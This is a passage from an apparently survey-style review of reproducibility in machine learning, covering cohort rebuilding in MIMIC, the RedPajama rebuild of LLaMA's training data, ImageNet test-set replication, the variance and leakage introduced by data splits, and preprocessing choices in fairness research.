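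Johnson and colleagues also compared their own models with the published ones. They used logistic regression and gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, and did not tune the settings of either. They compared the models by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5. For deaths in hospital, logistic regression equalled or beat the best published score in 14 of 22 experiments (64%), and gradient boosting did so in 18 (82%).

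These comparisons don't show that the elaborate models in the original papers added little, because each one compares scores on two different groups of patients. If the rebuilt cohort has more people who are plainly recovering or plainly dying, the two outcomes will be easier to tell apart with any model, and the AUROC will rise even if the method is no better. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that many of the original teams were not trying to set a record and used death prediction only as a sanity check on a model built for another purpose.

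The four experiments on the competition set come closest to a fair test, because nobody had to interpret any selection rules. Gradient boosting won three of them, one by only 0.0004, and logistic regression won the other. Even these comparisons are slightly flawed, because two of the studies reported a death rate of 13.85% and the rebuilt set has 14.35%, a difference of 20 deaths among 4,000 patients. Four experiments are too few to conclude that the elaborate models were better, but the 64% clearly does not establish that they were useless.

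### From prose to shared selection code

Since 2017, medical researchers have tried to replace written selection rules with code. *The MIMIC Code Repository* (Johnson, Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents public code for the MIMIC database, including scripts for extracting and preparing the data, so that two teams can at least start from the same definitions of common measurements.

Newer tools go further by making the cohort itself shareable. The software package Yet Another ICU Benchmark has one code repository that selects patients and defines labels, and another that trains and tests models. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) used it to apply a common set of definitions to several hospital datasets. This helps researchers compare different models on the same patients.

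Xu, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *ACES*, describe a small language for writing down cohort rules. One part of an ACES file states how a particular database records events such as an admission, a discharge or a death. The other part contains the selection logic, which does not depend on the database. Their example predicts death in hospital, and its file can be read as a series of steps:

1. Start at each hospital admission.
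2. Give the model everything up to 24 hours after admission, and require at least five recorded events in that period.
3. Require the patient to be alive and still in hospital after 48 hours.
4. Label the case by whichever comes next, discharge or death.

The file now includes the minimum stay, which many of the older papers omitted, and the treatment of early deaths. The example also shows why a file is better than a sentence. In their caption, Xu and colleagues write that the rule requires more than five records, but the file sets a minimum of five. A team that followed the caption instead of the file would lose every patient with exactly five records.

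On a public dataset, such a file should select exactly the same patients each time. A team can apply the same logic to another hospital's private records after rewriting the first part of the file. ACES reads data in the Medical Event Data Standard, a simple common format for patient records. *A Collection of Innovations in Medical AI for patient records in 2024* (2025) also describes a benchmark built on that format, which lets researchers validate their models across datasets without pooling the records.

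A selection file is of little use if the database has since changed. *SurvBench* (Mesinovic and Zhu, 2025) therefore checks the structure of every input file against a fixed release, such as version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV. *EHR2Trace* (2026) reports a stricter test of whether software produces the same dataset each time. Its developers built a synthetic dataset four times, changing the order of the inputs and the number of parallel processes, and obtained 60 byte-identical files. They also rebuilt MIMIC-IV stage by stage from saved inputs and got the same clinical tables. This agreement is much closer than anyone achieved with the 31 cohorts, but the task was easier because the same team ran the same code.

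Adoption of shared tools appears to lag. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), a review, still lists opaque preprocessing and inconsistent cohort definitions as obstacles. It also reports that replications of death-prediction models often have sample sizes that differ from the original by 25% or more, but this seems to repeat the 2017 result rather than add new evidence. Part of the problem is that shared tools can be too rigid. *A Multimodal Data Processing Pipeline for MIMIC-IV Dataset* (2026) compares its own software with six earlier tools and finds that none of the six lets users customise the cohort. A researcher using one of those tools to study kidney failure would have to write her own selection code, and another team trying to rebuild her dataset would again depend on how well she described it.

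Recent papers seem to report more of the basics. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) specifies adults, first ICU admissions and hospital stays of more than 24 hours, and gives a final count of 45,153 patients. It also describes removing patients with "excessively high missing data ratios", and a second team would need the exact cut-off to get the same count.

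Language-model agents may eventually do much of this work, but they will have to work from the same incomplete descriptions. In *Large Language Model-Based Agents for Automated Research Reproducibility* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o, now an old model, tried to repeat five studies of Alzheimer's disease from their abstracts and methods sections. The agents built the cohorts from assumptions based on the variable names and available data, rather than from the studies' explicit criteria. A stronger model should at least follow the stated criteria. It could also try hundreds of readings of a vague rule and keep those that yield the reported number of patients, much as the paper proposes for future agents. However, several readings may give a similar number, and in the Hug cohort, even the closest count came with a threefold difference in deaths.

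### Rebuilding the text behind LLaMA

Unlike patients in a database, the texts used to train a large language model don't generally have identification numbers. Developers collect them from the web and other sources, then filter them and remove duplicates. When Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, in 2023, it described the training data in a paper but did not publish the data. In the RedPajama project, the company Together AI and several universities set out to rebuild it.

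*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the attempt to rebuild Meta's dataset. Meta had named seven sources and described each in about a paragraph. The largest was Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes snapshots of the web several times a year. The others were C4 (an already filtered version of Common Crawl), computer code from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The rebuilt dataset contained about 1.2 trillion tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes), of which 878 billion came from Common Crawl.

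C4 gave no trouble, because it was available as a finished dataset. For several other sources, the team had to make its own decisions:

| Source | What the team was unsure of | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Which five snapshots Meta had used | Took one from each year from 2019 to 2023 |
| Common Crawl | How Meta had built the classifier that picks out high-quality pages | Trained its own on 300,000 web pages that Wikipedia cites |
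| Common Crawl | How high a page had to score to be kept | Chose a cut-off that gave about the same number of tokens as Meta's |
| GitHub | How Meta had recognised low-quality files | Wrote rules on line length, file type and the share of letters and digits |
| Wikipedia | Which copy Meta had used | Took the copy of 20 March 2023 |
| Books | How Meta had removed duplicates | Used SimHash, a method for finding nearly identical texts |

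Some of these were real gaps, but Meta had been clearer about others than the table suggests. Weber and colleagues write that LLaMA's snapshots dated from 2017 to 2020, yet three of the five they chose are from 2021 or later, so at most two can be the same. (They describe each as the first snapshot of its year, but the number of the 2019 one refers to the thirtieth week, in July.) They also note that Meta used copies of Wikipedia from June to August 2022, but they chose a later copy that was ready to download. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on another open training corpus, summarizes Meta's description as giving a threshold for duplicate books, an overlap of more than 90%, without explaining the method. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from convenience, so RedPajama is not a pure test of how closely a careful reader can rebuild a dataset from its description.

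The matching token count is no evidence that the rebuilt corpus contains the same web pages, because the team used that count to set the filter's cut-off, as Together announced when it released the data. Token count is normally a useful check on a rebuilt corpus. The count of 11,648 patients in the MIMIC study matched for much the same reason.

RedPajama, the rebuilt corpus, originally contained Books3, a collection of books that LLaMA had also used, but the team removed the books over copyright. Someone who downloads RedPajama now will not get quite the same data as the first users did in April 2023.

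### How the rebuilt models compared

If the corpus was close enough to Meta's, a model trained on it should perform about as well as LLaMA. Two projects tested this by training models of LLaMA's smallest size, 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Model | Training set-up | Average score | LLaMA on the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE | Different design, older hardware, lower learning rate | 43.1 | 47.2 |
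| OpenLLaMA | Meta's published settings | 55 | 53 |

The first comparison uses HELM, a collection of 16 tests, and the second uses 21 scores from another collection, so the averages cannot be compared across rows.

Weber and colleagues attribute RedPajama-INCITE's four-point deficit partly to the data and partly to the supercomputer, whose older chips forced them to use less suitable number formats and smaller learning steps. Together's *RedPajama 7B now available, instruct model outperforms all open 7B models* (2023) adds that the model followed the design of Pythia, another model family. Because so much changed at once, it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much the data contributed.

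Weber and colleagues also report that the model lags only on tests that use the probabilities it assigns to right and wrong answers, but their table doesn't fully support this. The four tests marked as this kind account for most of the gap, but the model also trails LLaMA on ten of the other 12, and by 2.2 points on average across the 12. On a second collection of eight tests, their table shows the two models tied at 68.8. That tie depends on a score of 52.5 for LLaMA on a set of easy science questions. OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* lists LLaMA at 68 by the measure that the table names, and at 52 by a different one. Somebody probably took the wrong figure, and with the right one LLaMA would be about two points ahead.

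OpenLLaMA is the more informative experiment. Geng and Liu trained it on RedPajama's data but kept Meta's published design and settings. They describe the dataset as the only difference from LLaMA, but there was at least one other, since they also trained their own tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens. Their model averaged two points higher than LLaMA, but this lead means little because it depends on two of the 21 scores, both of which look strangely low for LLaMA. Without those two, each model averages 54.

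So a corpus that certainly differed from Meta's produced a model about as good as Meta's, at least on these tests. This makes it less likely that the data was a significant reason for RedPajama-INCITE's weaker scores, as Weber and colleagues believe. It also supports Gundersen's looser standard of agreement. A team can test whether Meta's general recipe works without Meta's exact data, but it needs that data to answer questions about it, such as whether it included the answers to a test. Geng and Liu dropped two tests from their comparison because they suspected that their own model's training data included the answers. They could search that data, but nobody outside Meta can search LLaMA's.

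### What developers disclose in 2025 and 2026

Few later models would allow even this much. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) sorts language models into three groups. Developers of proprietary models keep the model private. Developers of open-weight models, such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1, let anyone download and run the trained model, but do not necessarily release the data. Only a few projects publish everything, including the data, the code and the records of the training process. Weber and colleagues complained in 2024 that most reports on leading models gave scarce details about the training data, if any. The exceptions they cite include OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia.

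The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score the major developers out of 100, suggests that developers have become less transparent. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

If a model is "open" in the sense that its weights are public, a replicator can run it on the same test and check its published score. To retrain it, or to find out which part of the data gave it some ability, she would need the training corpus or a description detailed enough to rebuild it, but neither is available for most leading models, open or closed.

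### A new test set for ImageNet

Even a team that follows a good description can introduce differences into the rebuilt dataset. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and for years researchers measured progress in image recognition by accuracy on its standard test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether researchers had adapted their models too closely to those images. They collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

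Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original collection process as closely as they could. Existing models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, a drop they equated with about five years of progress. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so earlier conclusions about which method was better still held.

The drop could mean that the models were worse than everyone had thought, or that the new pictures were harder. To rule out the second possibility, the team showed old and new pictures to paid online workers and asked which ones belonged to a given category. The share of workers who select a picture is a rough measure of how clear it is, so Recht and colleagues chose new pictures so that these shares matched those of the original set. Accuracy depended heavily on how the pictures were chosen. When the team instead kept only pictures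 that at least 70% of workers had selected, accuracy fell by only about 3 points, and when they took the most frequently selected ones, it rose slightly.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the matching had made the new set harder. With only about ten workers per picture, the measured share who select it depends partly on chance. Suppose every picture is either clear, so that 80% of all workers would select it, or unclear, so that 60% would. Either kind has about a one in five chance of getting exactly seven votes out of ten. If 80% of the original pictures are clear, an original picture with seven votes is most likely a clear one that got fewer votes than expected. If only 20% of the newly gathered pictures are clear, a new picture with seven votes is most likely an unclear one that got more votes than expected.

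Matching the votes would therefore pair clearer old photographs with less clear new ones. In this example, the old pictures with seven votes have a true average of 76%, and the new ones 64%. The photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered from the web were less clear on average than ImageNet's, because nobody had yet weeded out the bad ones. After correcting for the effect, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A more detailed account of how the ImageNet team chose its pictures would not have been enough to prevent this error. Recht and colleagues would also have needed more votes per picture, or a method that accounted for chance variation in the votes.

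## How much can an unreported data split change a result?

Two teams with identical copies of a dataset can get different scores if they put different records in the test set. Part of the difference is due to chance, and the size of that part depends mainly on how many records the test set has. A split can also leak information about the test records into training, which can change the score much more.

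### Chance differences between test sets

Suppose a trained model is right on a share *p* of all the records it could ever meet. Give each test record a score of 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. One such score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent scores has a variance *n* times smaller. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured accuracy and *p*:

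SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the formula √(p(1 − p) / n) for the standard error of a language model's accuracy on a test that marks each answer right or wrong, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of test records. For 90% accuracy on 1,000 records, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points.

A replicator compares two measured accuracies, each with a standard error of 0.95 points. If the two test sets are independent, the variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.95 = 1.34 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.6 points. If the original paper reports 91% and the replicator gets 89% on her own test set, the two models may be equally good.

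With 10,000 test records, the margin is only 0.8 points, so an unreported split matters much less. For a model with 80% accuracy tested on 10% of the Pima diabetes data (77 women), the margin is about 13 points. The highest and lowest published accuracies compared earlier differ by only 11 points, so the splits alone could account for the difference if each accuracy came from one random test set of that size.

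The formula tends to understate how much a new split can change a score, because the split also changes the training set and therefore the model. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that changing the split moved scores much more than changing the random starting weights of a neural network, although most deep-learning evaluations vary only those weights. The formula also assumes that the test records are independent. When Miller recalculated the standard error for a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the links between those questions, it tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Several records from one patient could have a similar effect.

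*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) points out that two researchers with the same data but different random splits may disagree about whether a result is statistically significant, and proves that their estimates converge if each averages over enough splits. But *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) shows that repeated splitting does not reduce the error that comes from the dataset being only one of many possible samples.

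In cross-validation, researchers split the data into several parts, often five, and use each in turn as the test set. They commonly calculate a margin of error from the spread of the scores. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested such margins on 1,833 datasets by setting aside half of each dataset and cross-validating on the rest. The nominal 95% interval contained the score on the held-out half only 55% of the time. This makes the intervals look somewhat worse than they are, because the held-out half also has sampling error, and even a perfect interval would contain its score only about 83% of the time. But a replicator who uses a fresh test set is making much the same comparison, so she should expect her score to fall outside the published interval quite often.

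### Comparing models on the same records

Most papers are meant to show that one model beats another, and testing both on the same records helps. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to giving two students the same exam. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's questions may have been easier. The ten-point gap is better evidence of a difference in ability when both students took the same exam.

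When two models are tested on the same records, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the scores' variances minus twice the scores' covariance. The covariance is positive when both models do poorly on the same records, as they usually do.

Suppose model A gets 900 of 1,000 records right and model B gets 920. On separate test sets, the 95% margin for the difference is 2.5 points, so B's two-point lead could be luck. On a shared test set, the records that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out. If B alone is right on 30 records and A alone on 10, the margin falls to 1.2 points and the lead is probably real. Wang's own example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, treating the two scores as independent requires an 11-point difference for significance, while comparing the models problem by problem typically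 requires about 8.

The ranking of methods within one paper is more reliable than their scores when the methods share a data split. A team loses this advantage if it copies a rival's score from a paper that used a different split, and a replicator loses it if they cannot find out what the original split was.

Even when experiments use the same records, a single split can favour the model that does worse on average. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compares the language models BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. XLM-RoBERTa often wins on individual splits, but its training sometimes fails, which pulls its average below BERT's. BERT came first in 24% of runs with a single split and in 56% with an average over 20 splits.

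### Standard splits and random splits

For many popular datasets, researchers have settled on one standard split, so they all test on the same records and can describe the split in a few words. But a field may then spend years choosing methods that happen to suit that one test set.

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, examined the effect of data splits in part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a text as a noun, verb and so on. They chose nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each reported at the time as the most accurate yet on the *Wall Street Journal* articles in the Penn Treebank corpus. They could not get three of them to compile or run. On the standard split, the other six came within 0.22 points of their published accuracies, and two matched exactly. The six also ranked in the same order as in the published results, and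 the difference between any two of them was statistically significant.

Gorman and Bedrick then retrained all six taggers on 20 random splits of the same articles, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They did the same with OntoNotes, in which an annotator had relabelled many of the same articles. The table gives the number of random splits, out of 20, on which the second tagger of each pair was significantly better than the first.

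| Pair | Penn Treebank | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 20 | 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 20 | 20 |

On the Penn Treebank, four of the five steps in the ranking held on almost every random split. The exception was the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS, which was only 0.13 points on the standard split, or about 170 of 129,654 words. The Stanford tagger scored lower than LAPOS on only two of the 20 random splits, but its lead was usually not significant after a strict correction for repeated testing. On OntoNotes, it scored lower on 14 of 20. The standard split was therefore not misleading about large improvements, but it made one very small improvement look certain.

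Gorman and Bedrick recommended random splits for comparing systems. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied that random splits also overstate how well models perform. They scored a model for each of seven language tasks on random splits, on splits with short sentences for training and long ones for testing, and on adversarial splits, which make the test part as unlike the training part as possible. They then tested on new text from similar sources, such as another news agency or a later year.

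The models did worse on the new text than on random splits in all seven tasks. Søgaard and colleagues measured the share of a random guesser's errors that the model avoided. This share fell most in the task of detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, from 81% on random splits to 45% on the new text. For part-of-speech tagging, it fell from 96.2% to 92.7%. Even the adversarial splits overestimated performance on the new text in four of the seven tasks.

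Random splits could also lead to choosing the wrong model. When Søgaard and colleagues removed the last layer of their tagger, which takes neighbouring tags into account, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new text.

The two papers address partly different questions. Gorman and Bedrick wanted to know which tagger is better on text like the Penn Treebank, and random splits are a sensible way to test that. Søgaard and colleagues wanted to know how well a tagger will do on the text its users have. If English reports from the Chinese agency Xinhua are simply a different kind of text from the *Wall Street Journal*, the drop is little evidence about splits, but a user would still expect a news tagger to cope with both. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) attributes the lack of agreement in this debate to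 experiments with too few languages, datasets, splits and models.

Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, had no standard data split. In *Exploring Data Splitting Strategies for the Evaluation of Recommendation Models*, Meng, McCreadie and colleagues (2020) tested seven models on two datasets, using three common ways of splitting the data. The ranking of the models changed so much with the split that the researchers considered much of the published literature non-comparable, even where papers used the same data and measures. *Time to Split* (2025) still found that rankings changed with the split on most of its datasets.

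### How a split lets information leak

Gorman and Bedrick noticed that all six taggers did slightly better on random splits than on the standard one. They suspected this was because a random split puts sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, for instance, the word "asbestos" appears 15 times in a single training article and only once in the test set. If some of that article's sentences had been in the test set, the tagger would have learned the word from those still in the training set.

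This is a mild form of leakage. It becomes serious when the records on the two sides belong to the same person. Imagine 1,000 scans, two each from 500 patients, and a model that recognises any patient it has seen before and repeats the diagnosis it learned. On new patients it is right 70% of the time. If a researcher splits the scans at random, with 80% for training, then about 80% of the test scans belong to patients whose other scan is in the training set. The expected test accuracy is

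0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 70% = 94%.

Suppose a researcher has two scans of each patient and divides the scans into training and test sets. If a patient's two scans can end up in different sets, her model scores 94% on the test set. If she keeps both scans in the same set, it scores 70%, which is the figure a doctor would see with new patients. With 200 test scans, chance could not plausibly produce a gap of 24 points.

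Duplicates shared between the training and test sets can also change a result, and near-duplicates are harder to spot. *Refnd* (2026) reports that a neural network's predictions for peptides (short chains of amino acids) had a correlation of 0.664 with the true values under a random split. Keeping similar sequences on the same side of the split lowered the correlation to about 0.51. Within one random split, the correlation was 0.729 for test peptides with a close relative in the training set and 0.498 for those without.

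If a model is supposed to predict the future, a random split can also leak information by letting it train on records from after the ones it has to predict. Søgaard and colleagues trained models to write headlines and tested them on news from 2004. The model trained on 1994–1998 beat copying the article's first sentence by only about half as much as the model trained on 1999–2003 did, partly because news agencies had largely switched from "U.S." to "US". A model trained on a random half of all ten years did about as well as the one trained on the recent years, so a test that mixes the years would hide how quickly such a model goes out of date.

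Leakage can also come from preprocessing before the split, as in scikit-learn's demonstration with random labels.

### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews in which researchers had described errors in their own fields' use of machine learning. The reviews covered 17 fields, and all 22 reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. According to Roth, the count had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

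Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that reported errors, so these numbers don't show how common leakage is. They call their count a lower bound. Most of the reviewers had read only the papers, not the code, so they would have missed any leak the text did not reveal. Seven of the 22 reviews found problems even in work on standard datasets, often because the field had no fixed split or measure.

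Kapoor and Narayanan also examined the prediction of civil wars closely. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models such as random forests did far better than logistic regression. From 124 papers, Kapoor and Narayanan selected the 12 that predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. They found leakage in four of the 12, the only four that claimed complex models were clearly better.

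Kapoor and Narayanan corrected errors in four papers. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others had reused a dataset with values filled in this way, and the fourth used features that stood in for the outcome. After the corrections, the complex models in three of the papers were no better than logistic regression. In the remaining paper, their lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

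Chance was a problem in this field too. Nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or margin of error when they compared models. One, by Blair and Sambanis, had only 11 outbreaks of civil war in its test set. It reported an AUROC of 0.85, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that figure.

### Which kinds of leakage matter most

Roth measured the effect of different kinds of leakage on 2,047 public datasets. All were tables with a yes-or-no outcome, and half had fewer than about 1,900 records. For each kind of leakage, he ran the same experiment with and without it, using the same folds, and compared the AUROC.

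| Mistake | Average change in AUROC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling columns before splitting | 0.000 | 2,047 |
| Scaling, encoding and compressing columns before splitting | −0.007 | 2,047 |
| Selecting features before splitting, fewer features than records | +0.001 | 72 |
| The same, with more than one feature per ten records | +0.018 | 49 |
| Replacing categories with their average outcome before splitting | +0.021 | 1,208 |
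| Using the test set to decide when to stop training | +0.008 | 2,047 |
| Choosing the best of 10 models by test score | +0.040 | 2,047 |
| Splitting at random when records have a time order | +0.023 | 14 |
| Putting records of the same advertisement on both sides | +0.01 | 1 |

Scaling before the split, the error that textbooks warn about most, made practically no difference to scores. It uses the test records but not their labels, and a few hundred extra records barely change a column's average. The mistakes with larger effects let test labels influence the model or the choice between models. Copying test records into the training set also raised scores, by 0.013 to 0.026 when Roth copied 10% of them and used models that memorise easily.

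In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) found much the same pattern in 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets. Replacing categories with their average outcome added 2.4 points of AUROC, selecting features early added 1.9, and copying a fifth of the test records into training added 1.5. Scaling and filling gaps with medians changed almost nothing. Sharma added meaningless columns to provoke the first two effects, so their exact sizes are a poor guide to ordinary datasets. The size also depends on the model, as copied records raised the score of random forests by 2.6 points and that of logistic regression by 0.7.

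The result for medians seems to contradict the civil-war papers, where filling gaps before the split badly distorted the results. The likely explanation is the difference in methods. A column median ignores the outcome, but a more elaborate method may use every other column, including the outcome, in which case the filled-in value contains information about the outcome. Filling gaps with separate medians for diabetic and non-diabetic women has this flaw.

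Some of Roth's larger figures are less solid than the near-zero ones. The faulty procedure that picks the best of 10 models gains 0.040 over one that picks a model at random, but part of this gain is real, since some models are better than others. Roth estimates that about 90% of it is luck on datasets of typical size, but he bases this on a second experiment, in which he reported the best of 10 random seeds. He gives the average gain in that experiment as 0.045 in one place, but in another gives 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression. He also concludes that the gain from picking seeds disappears by 5,000 records, because it falls from 0.059 at 2,000 records to 0.007 at 5,000. Under his own theory, luck shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the gain should fall only to about 0.037. The larger samples came from a different group of datasets, which may explain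 the steeper drop.

There is the least evidence about the leaks that depend most directly on how researchers split the data. Roth had 14 datasets with a real time order and one with groups, because most public datasets no longer contain the columns that identify a patient or customer. He expects larger effects in medical and commercial data, and the peptide result supports this expectation. The small numbers at the bottom of the table are therefore no reason to worry less about patients who appear in both the training and test data.

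### What an undescribed split hides

A reader who does not know the split can neither repeat the experiment exactly nor check it for leakage. In the example with 500 patients, "we used 80% of the scans for training and 20% for testing" fits both the split that gives 94% and the one that gives 70%. A second team that keeps each patient's scans on one side of the split will get about 70% and cannot tell whether the original score was inflated or its own program is faulty. Gundersen and colleagues tried to replicate 22 studies, and the four with undescribed splits may have failed for either of these reasons or for another.

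When researchers share the split itself, others can find problems that a written description would not reveal. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) examined the published training and test sets for a recommender called SpectralCF. In a random split, popular items are about equally dominant in both sets. The Gini index, a measure of that dominance, should have been about 0.78 in the test set, but it was 0.92. This made the published test set easier to predict than a random one. The paper does not establish how the difference arose.

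Sometimes only the code shows how the data was used. Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues (2026), in *PRAISE*, describe three chemistry students and their tutor who retrained a published model that predicts which molecules an enzyme acts on. They suspected leakage because the validation set seemed to play a part in training. They learned from the code that the developers had retrained the chosen models on the training and validation data together, which is common practice, and had then used the test set only once, at the end. When the students trained on the training set alone, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They eventually attributed the drop to the smaller training set and normal variation between runs, though it had first looked like the effect of removing a leak.

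## Can unreported preprocessing change which method wins?

Two teams can start with the same records and the same split but train on different data because one of them merged two categories or rescaled a column. Their scores will probably differ a little, but that may not matter if the same method wins. Many changes in preprocessing, though not all, seem to leave rankings by accuracy unchanged, but rankings by fairness change much more easily.

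Most of the evidence comes from research on fairness in machine learning, which studies whether models make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. Researchers choose a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age, and use it to divide people into groups. They often don't report how they formed the groups.

### How well fairness papers describe their data

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 142 papers published between 2014 and mid-2021. Many of the papers used several datasets, so the team counted 280 uses of 36 tabular datasets. In 262 of these uses, researchers trained a predictive model. For each one, the team graded whether a reader could work out the target (what the model predicts), the features it receives, and the protected attributes. The grade was "yes", "no", or "guessable" if someone familiar with the dataset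 could make a reasonable guess.

The target was unclear in 41 of the 262 uses (16%) and the protected attributes in 23 (9%). The features were unclear in 98 uses and could be guessed in another 34, which together make up half of the total. Code was available for 108 of the 280 uses (39%), not counting code that implemented a new method but left out the paper's experiments.

These grades are fairly generous. The team also read supplements and code, and searched the web for code that a paper did not link to, so a use could pass even if the paper explained nothing. The grades also cover only which columns the researchers used, but a second team would need to know how they filled gaps and filtered rows as well.

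Simson and colleagues later looked at fairness papers from two 2023 conferences. Eight of the ten most popular datasets were the same as before, but this check covered only the choice of datasets and protected attributes, so it doesn't show whether descriptions had improved. Newer audits of other fields suggest that the problem is current and extends beyond fairness research. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Of these, 67 identified their data specifically and only 19 linked to their code. Of the 67, 24 had at least one dead link. In *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 517 papers and found that splits with similar names can be made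 by different procedures.

### Eight ways to handle race

COMPAS is a dataset about criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica compiled it to investigate racial bias in a risk score used by US courts. The dataset has six categories for race: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other.

Simson and colleagues found 69 papers that used COMPAS, and could reconstruct how race was handled in 59 of them. They found eight approaches. In 38 papers, the researchers deleted some groups, most often everyone except African-American and white defendants. In 20, they kept everyone but merged groups, for instance into "African-American" and "Other". Only one paper kept all six categories, and 53 ended up with two groups. The papers also used different versions of the file, so their data varied more than these eight approaches show.

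Such choices can decide which of two models looks fairer. One common measure starts from the true positive rate, which here is the share of rearrested defendants whose rearrest the model predicted. The smaller the gap between the groups' rates, the fairer the model. Suppose that the test set contains 800 white defendants who were rearrested and 400 from the smaller groups, and that two models have these rates:

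| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| African-American defendants | 70% | 70% |
| White defendants | 50% | 53% |
| Smaller groups together | 65% | 41% |
| **Gap if researchers drop the smaller groups** | 20 points | 17 points |
| **Gap if they merge them with white defendants** | 15 points | 21 points |
| **Gap if they keep three groups (highest minus lowest)** | 20 points | 29 points |

With these invented figures, model B is fairer if researchers drop the smaller groups, and model A is fairer if they merge or keep them. Each model's predictions are the same in all three cases. In a real study, dropping people from the training data would change the models too.

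### Seven versions of one bank dataset

Simson and colleagues measured the effect of such choices on Bank Marketing, a dataset about a Portuguese bank's phone calls to sell long-term deposits. The model has to predict whether the client signed up. Nine papers in the sample used this dataset, and they differed in three ways:

- **Version.** The original source offers four versions, and the papers used two of them. One has extra columns and slightly fewer calls.
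- **Protected attribute.** Papers chose age, job or marital status, and one chose both age and job.
- **Coding.** Papers that chose age divided it into two groups in three different ways.

The nine papers used seven different combinations of these choices. There may have been more, because the team treated two codings as the same when they differed only for clients aged exactly 60. It also assumed the most common coding for a paper that mentioned none, and it ignored differences in the other features.

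The team then trained 13 models under each of the seven combinations, using ten train-test splits. Twelve were the default models of AutoGluon, a program that automates model training, and the thirteenth was logistic regression. The team ranked the models once by F1 score and once by equalized odds difference, a fairness measure.

F1 combines precision, the share of the model's predicted sign-ups that really happened, with recall, the share of real sign-ups that it predicted:

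F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model picks 100 clients, of whom 60 sign up, and 120 clients sign up in total, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.55.

Equalized odds difference is usually the larger of two gaps between groups, the gap in true positive rates (recall) and the gap in false positive rates (among people who did not sign up, the share the model predicted would). *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) defines it this way, but the formula in the appendix of *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* includes only the true-positive gap. The appendix also discusses the results in terms of true positives, so this is probably what the team computed, but a replicator would have to check the code.

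To compare two rankings, the team used Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the number of places a model moves between two rankings of 13 models, and there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (13 × (13² − 1)) = 1 − Σ*d*² / 364.

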